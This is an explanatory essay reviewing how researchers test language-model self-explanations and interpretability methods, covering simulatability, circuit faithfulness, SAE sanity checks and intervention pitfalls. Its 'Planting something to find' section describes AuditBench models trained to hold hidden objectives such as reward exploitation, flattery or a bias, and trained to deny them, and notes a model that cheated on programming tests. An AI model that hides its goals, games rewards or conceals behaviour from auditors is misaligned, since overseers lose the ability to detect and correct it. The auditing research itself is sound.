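If a model's explanation for why eagles can fly is that "all birds can fly", a reader will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too. *Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) turned this expectation into a test called counterfactual simulatability. A reader sees a question, the model's answer and its explanation, then infers how the model would answer related questions. Precision is the share of these inferences that match the model's actual answers, excluding questions for which the explanation implies no answer.

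One way to check a model's explanation is to see whether it correctly predicts the model's answers to related questions. In one case, GPT-4 explained that a bacon sandwich is hard to get in Casablanca because people in Morocco don't commonly eat pork, but answered no when asked whether pork belly is hard to find there. On yes-or-no questions of this kind, the precision of GPT-4's explanations (the share of its answers that matched what the explanations implied) was 81.1% when it wrote them before the answer and 83.9% when it wrote them afterwards. Guessing would give about 50%. The test can detect bad explanations, since precision fell to 38.2% when the researchers made a model defend an answer it had rejected.

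People's ratings of an explanation's plausibility had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.02). Training a model to write explanations that people like may therefore not make those explanations more accurate.

A precision of 80% doesn't show how much the explanation helped, because the reader might have predicted most of the answers anyway. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure accuracy with and without the explanation and calculate

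$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}.$$

If accuracy rises from 70% to 80%, the gain is 0.10/0.30, or 33% of the possible improvement. The study tested 18 models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on 7,000 pairs of cases, such as two patients who differ in one or two features. Five LLMs, some of them also among the 18, made the predictions. Every model's explanations improved the predictions, by between 11% and 37% of the possible improvement.

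The explanations seem to contain some self-knowledge. When Mayne and colleagues replaced a model's explanation with one from another model that had given the same answer, the gain was 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points lower. This difference is small, so most of the benefit came from information an outsider could also have supplied. Depending on the model, about 5–15% of the explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men rather than swerve into four women, explaining that it would avoid taking active measures, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

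Human readers have benefited less. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 people to predict GPT-4's answers. Their accuracy was 61.4% without explanations and 63.4% with them, a difference of 14 correct predictions out of 700 that could be chance. Their confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Explanations that make people much more confident but hardly more accurate could do harm in lending decisions.

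LLM readers are cheaper than people but not a reliable substitute for them. In the same study, an LLM judge agreed with the human predictions only about 60% of the time. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan et al., 2026) found that explanations changed few of the LLM readers' predictions, perhaps because the readers mostly did the task themselves. They had to predict a text classifier's labels on test cases, half of which the classifier had got wrong, so a reader who always gave the correct label would score 50%. With only the task description and class names, LLM readers scored above 70% on several datasets, so they must have shared many of the classifier's mistakes.

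When the class names were hidden, the best-scoring explanation only revealed that "Class 0" meant "surgeon", which tells the reader nothing about how the classifier works. Poché and colleagues recommend including such an explanation as a control.

All these tests use answers from a short list. For longer answers, *Counterfactual Simulatability of LLM Explanations for Generation Tasks* (2025) gives the example of a model that says its news summaries include the key event. A reader can infer that a summary of an article about the Paris Olympics will mention the opening ceremony, but not how it will be worded. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) had predictors judge specific claims about open-ended responses instead. The two Qwen models' ordinary explanations of their odd behaviour and mistakes did not help any of five LLM readers. After the models were trained to explain themselves, their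 explanations helped weak readers and misled strong ones, because the explanations were specific, confident and often wrong.

### Changing parts of the network

Explanations of a model's internals allow a more direct test. If a researcher claims that a certain circuit (a set of components and connections) does a task, then the rest of the network should hardly matter. The Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) introduced in *MIB*, tests this on tasks such as completing "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to". Everything outside the circuit takes the values it would have for a different prompt, one that calls for another answer. With $m$ as the model's preference between the two answers, the circuit's faithfulness is

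$$f = \frac{m(\text{circuit}) - m(\text{nothing})}{m(\text{whole model}) - m(\text{nothing})},$$

where "nothing" means that every component takes its value from the other prompt. If $m$ is 4 for the whole model, −4 for nothing and 2 for the circuit, then $f$ is 6/8, or 0.75.

A circuit can also score above 1. If it leaves out heads that suppress the right answer, it does the task better than the model, which makes it a worse description of the model. The benchmark therefore has two scores, each covering circuits of many sizes. One measures how high $f$ is, and the other measures how close it is to 1.

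On the second score, where zero is perfect, random circuits in Llama-3.1-8B got 0.74 on the sentence about Mary and John. The best methods, which use gradients to estimate the effect of every connection, got 0.01. The methods did less well on difficult school science questions, a more realistic task, where the best score was 0.18.

Mueller and colleagues also trained one model to contain a known circuit, so that explanations could be checked against it. The best method ranked a true connection above a false one 81% of the time. A method that changed one connection at a time and measured the exact effect did so only 28% of the time, which is worse than guessing. That method is slow, so it may have been run on too few examples, or the separate effects may not show what the connections do together.

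A second part of the benchmark tests claims about what the activations represent. Someone might claim that a model adds 17 and 25 by carrying a one, and that certain directions in its activations represent the carry. If they are right, replacing the values along those directions with ones recorded during 30 + 47, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. The table shows how often such swaps had the predicted result in Llama-3.1-8B, averaged over layers.

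| How researchers chose what to swap | Answer letter | Position of the right option | Carried one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Directions trained to match the concept | 88% | 74% | 54% |
| Individual numbers in the activation | 85% | 69% | 47% |
| SAE features | 74% | 55% | 38% |

SAEs did worse here than the raw numbers they were meant to improve on. Llama may not carry the one, just as Claude did not when it added 36 and 59, so the low scores in the last column don't necessarily mean that the methods failed.

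### Planting something to find

Researchers can also create a ground truth by training a model to have a secret and asking auditors to find it. Marks and colleagues did this in 2025 with a model that had a hidden objective of exploiting its reward. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that four teams audited the model without knowing its objective, and three found it.

Human auditors are scarce, and they can't repeat a test once they know the answer. AuditBench instead uses an AI agent to investigate 56 target models based on Llama 3.3 70B. Each target has one of 14 behaviours, such as flattering users or praising only researchers from Anthropic, and further training taught it not to confess. The agent, Claude Haiku 4.5, investigates a target, then makes ten guesses and succeeds if any of them is right. These are some of its success rates with different tools, each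 added to ordinary chat.

| Tool | Success rate |
|---|---|
| A second model writes openings for the target to continue as plain text | 58.0% |
| A second model sets up chats in which the target writes the user's turn | 53.2% |
| Ordinary chat only | 35.5% |
| Adding an "honesty" direction to the activations | 22.3% |

The best tools needed no access to the network's internals. Tools that used the internals raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of targets, but did slightly worse than chat alone on targets with stronger training against confessing. Similarly, auditors with a natural language autoencoder succeeded only 12–15% of the time on another planted motive.

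The test measures a tool together with the agent using it, so a tool can find relevant evidence and still have a low success rate. For a model that cheated on programming tests, SAE features pointed to the format of programming problems, but the agent kept asking generic questions. In another group of targets, SAEs raised the detection of a bias against AI regulation from 1 of 16 runs to 8 of 16. A better agent might reverse some of the rankings.

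Finding a planted behaviour shows that a tool can lead to a true conclusion about what a model does, but not that it can explain how the network produces the behaviour. Planted behaviours may also be unusually easy to find, because narrow fine-tuning leaves clear traces in a model's activations.

### Random networks that look interpretable

A method that finds meaningful features in a trained network should find far fewer in one that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies with random weights. For the largest model, LLM-written labels could be used to identify where the features were active almost equally well in the trained and random versions.

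In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) instead kept the model and made part of the SAE random. In some versions the directions stayed at or near their random starting values, and in another the patterns that activate each feature were random. These SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for editing facts, while fully trained ones scored 0.90 and 0.72. On artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four types of SAE reproduced the activations fairly well (71% of the variance) but recovered only 7–9% of the features, while the fourth recovered 43%.

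There are good replies to both studies. A random network preserves much of the structure of its input, so an SAE may describe it correctly. Heap and colleagues found that features from a random network mostly respond to single tokens, while those from a trained network become more abstract in later layers. They also cite earlier work in which scores did distinguish trained one-layer models from random ones. In the second study, the other half of each SAE could still learn. One version only required directions to keep a cosine similarity of 0.8 with their starting values, so each could still gain a component of up to 0.6 in a useful new direction. The results are stronger evidence against the scores than against all the features, and researchers can easily run the same control.

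### Several perfect explanations

A mechanistic explanation is supposed to identify which algorithm a network uses, and different algorithms can have the same outputs. For example, a network could compute XOR (whether two inputs differ) by checking that at least one input is on but not both, or by checking whether the first is on without the second or the second without the first.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons for this task. It has 18 connections, few enough to check every possible circuit. Many different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour perfectly, and each had several valid interpretations. Swapping tests like those in the benchmark didn't identify a single explanation either, because two different algorithms passed them perfectly, each in several places in the network.

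Méloux and colleagues discuss whether an explanation has to be unique. If two circuits both let engineers predict and change the model's behaviour, either may be good enough. A network can also contain real duplicates, such as two attention heads that do the same job. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) adds that a model may handle different examples of one task with different mechanisms. It finds that circuits for variants of the same task can have little overlap, and suggests grouping the examples before looking for circuits.

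These replies work well for engineering. They are less satisfying for a lender that has to give an applicant the actual reasons for a refusal, because two incompatible accounts can't both describe the calculation that led to it. Further tests can rule out some accounts, but passing one test perfectly doesn't show that an account is right.

### Interventions that take the wrong path

An intervention can also change the answer in a way that the model never uses by itself. Suppose two numbers in an activation are (1, 0) when an applicant has missed payments and (−1, 0) when she hasn't. The first number has no effect on later layers. An intervention that raised the second to 1 would make the model refuse her, but without one the second number is always 0, so missed payments don't affect the answer through this activation.

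A researcher tests the diagonal direction (1, 1) by replacing the part of (−1, 0) along it with the corresponding part of (1, 0), which gives (0, 1). The swap has moved harmless information into the second number, where later layers respond to it, so the model refuses the applicant. The researcher wrongly concludes that the diagonal represents missed payments and causes refusals.

Swapping uses values recorded from real inputs, which Mueller and colleagues cite as its advantage over adding noise or fixed values. This advantage holds when a whole component is swapped, but swapping only a direction within one can produce values that never occur naturally, such as (0, 1) in the example. Researchers can check for this by swapping the entire activation. In the example, that gives (1, 0) and the answer stays the same, so the researcher can see that something is wrong. This check matters most for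 directions that training has selected for their effect on the answer.

The honesty direction in AuditBench shows a related danger. Adding it strongly affected what the models said but didn't make their statements true. The models often falsely admitted to misconduct, which sent the agent after the wrong leads.

### Which tests get harder as models grow?

Deletion and prediction tests use only inputs and outputs, so a larger model needs more computation per run but not more runs. Longer prompts and open-ended answers complicate these tests more than extra parameters do. Mayne and colleagues expect hint experiments to lose their value as better models stop following misleading hints. Prediction tests don't have this problem because any useful model changes its answer when the relevant facts change, so there will always be changes to predict. Mayne and colleagues found that explanations improved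 with size among small models, but they found no clear trend among the leading companies' models.

The measured benefit of an explanation depends partly on how capable its reader is. In Hong and Roth's study, explanations raised a weak LLM judge's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and a stronger one's by about 15, because the stronger judge already predicted more of the answers without them.

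Intervention tests are the most limited by model size. Measuring the exact effect of each connection takes a separate run for each one, and Mueller and colleagues could not do this for models with 2 billion parameters or more. Gradient-based estimates need only a few passes regardless of the number of connections, so researchers can still find a circuit in a large model, but they cannot check every alternative. Controls with random weights may also be less reassuring in larger models, since Heap and colleagues found clearer differences between trained and random networks in their smallest models than in their largest.

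Planting a behaviour is practical in a model with 70 billion parameters, and larger models don't necessarily take more work to audit. In AuditBench, the training method made a large difference to the agent's success. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded 51.3% of the time on targets that had learned their behaviour from written descriptions of it and had weaker training against confessing. It succeeded 22.2% of the time on targets that had learned from example conversations and had stronger training against confessing. Sheshadri and colleagues don't know which of these groups a future leading model would most resemble.
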